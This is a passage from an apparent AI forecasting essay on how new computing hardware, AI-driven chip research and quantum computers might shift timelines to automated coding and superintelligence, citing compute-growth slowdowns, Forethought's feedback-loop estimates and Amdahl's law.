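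The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they have long tails. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would come after October 2070, and Halstead gave the same chance that it would come after January 2050. A device that arrives in 2038 would be in time to matter in those cases.

Hardware would still matter after AI reached the forecast milestone. A company with one superhuman AI researcher would want to run as many copies as its chips allowed. Forecasts of a single date leave this effect out because they predict when an ability will first appear, not how widely people will be able to use it.

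### If spending stops growing

A hardware gain saves the most time when other sources of growth in computation slow down. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. Scaling that took about six years would then take 20 to 25. If computation had been growing fivefold a year, the slowdown would reduce that to 1.5- to 1.7-fold, and a tenfold hardware gain would save 4 to 6 years.

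Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects an even sharper slowdown for the world's total AI computing power. Annual growth has already fallen from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and would reach 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. At that rate, a tenfold gain from new hardware would equal about ten years of compute growth. METR's simplified model doesn't reach a rate that low until 2058, but it covers one leading developer, which can also increase its compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

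Growth would slow for other reasons even if money remained plentiful. Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that training runs would stop getting longer, because developers can't wait many months to start turning a model into a product. That alone would reduce the growth of training computation from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects also take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion cluster, for instance, will take an estimated four to five years, and a major upgrade of a chip factory about two.

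A slowdown would also lengthen the time between AI automating coding and reaching superintelligence. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) changed a setting so that AI automated coding around 2040, and the time from there to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers ran further tests and guessed that slower growth in compute was the main reason.

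Spending showed little sign of stalling by late 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A stall could also hurt the new devices. Investors who lost confidence in AI would probably cut funding for risky hardware first. If a shortage of lithography machines caused the stall, new devices made in the most advanced factories would compete with GPUs for those machines.

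Devices made with older processes would have an advantage in that case. TetraMem's resistive-memory chips, for instance, don't need EUV lithography. Once such chips can hold large language models, they could add computing power that the leading factories couldn't supply, even if each chip were no better than a GPU.

### If AI does the chip research

AI that reaches a milestone without new hardware could also speed up the development of that hardware through what Forethought calls the chip technology feedback loop. AI designs better chips, the chips provide more computing power, and that power lets more AI researchers work on the next design. Forethought distinguishes this from a software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories.

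Forethought estimates how far each loop could go before it reaches physical limits.

| Source of growth | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology, present kind | about 2 |
| Chip technology, near the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |

The software figure starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP to reach similar abilities, which is five orders of magnitude more. It adds another four to ten because an ideal learner would have better data and algorithms than the brain, then takes the middle of the range. The estimate is therefore very rough, but software clearly has more room to improve than chips. New kinds of devices would provide about four of the 23 orders of magnitude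 possible on Earth from all three loops.

The AI Futures Project leaves this loop out of its model, but Eli Lifland allows for it when he adjusts the results by hand. In December 2025 the model's estimate was a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. He raised this to 60%, partly because AI could also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. He wrote that hardware research takes longer than software research, but that a year might be enough for a substantial effect.

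The main difficulty is that AI can speed up thinking more easily than manufacturing. Suppose a new device needs ten more years, half for design and analysis and half for making and testing prototypes. If AI does the first half ten times faster, Amdahl's law gives a total of 5.5 years. A device due in 2038 would arrive in mid-2033 if the AI started at the beginning of 2028. Even if AI did the design and analysis instantly, the device would take five years.

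AI could also shorten the physical half of hardware development, for example by simulating a material accurately enough to skip several prototypes. Chips made with ordinary transistors would benefit most, because they need few new manufacturing steps. Normal Computing's AI-designed Monad accelerator needed no new manufacturing because it ran on an existing chip.

More AI researchers may not help in proportion to their number, either. According to a report presented in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* in July 2026, the progress of millions of virtual researchers working in parallel may be limited by how well they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Chip development seems especially exposed to this limit, since each prototype depends on measurements from the one before.

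The software loop would also have a head start. In METR's simulations, software becomes at least 1,000 times more efficient by 2035. At the present rate, chip price-performance would rise only about 36-fold from the start of 2026 by then. New devices would then matter mainly if developers ran out of software improvements or had to wait for more computing power to test them.

### Quantum computers as a sudden jump

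Any improvement quantum computers bring to AI would probably be sudden rather than a steady percentage each year. A quantum computer below a certain size is useless for a given problem, but a larger one could be much faster than any ordinary computer. Jaime Sevilla, who later became director of Epoch AI, and Pablo Moreno considered the consequences in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* (2019).

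"Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research" argues that quantum computing would lead to a compute overhang, in which a large amount of computing power suddenly becomes available for known methods. It contrasts this with an algorithmic overhang, in which new methods let AI do much more with the same machines. For most purposes, AI safety researchers could therefore treat a quantum computer as a very fast ordinary one, without understanding the physics in depth.

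In the formula, such a jump is a very large G. A millionfold gain in all of AI's computation would bring the forecast forward by 8.6 years at fivefold annual growth, far more than any other device could. But the gain would apply only to calculations that have a fast quantum algorithm, and researchers know of none for AI's dense matrix multiplications. If a quantum computer eliminated 1% of AI's computing cost, G would be 1.01, and the forecast would move forward by about two days.
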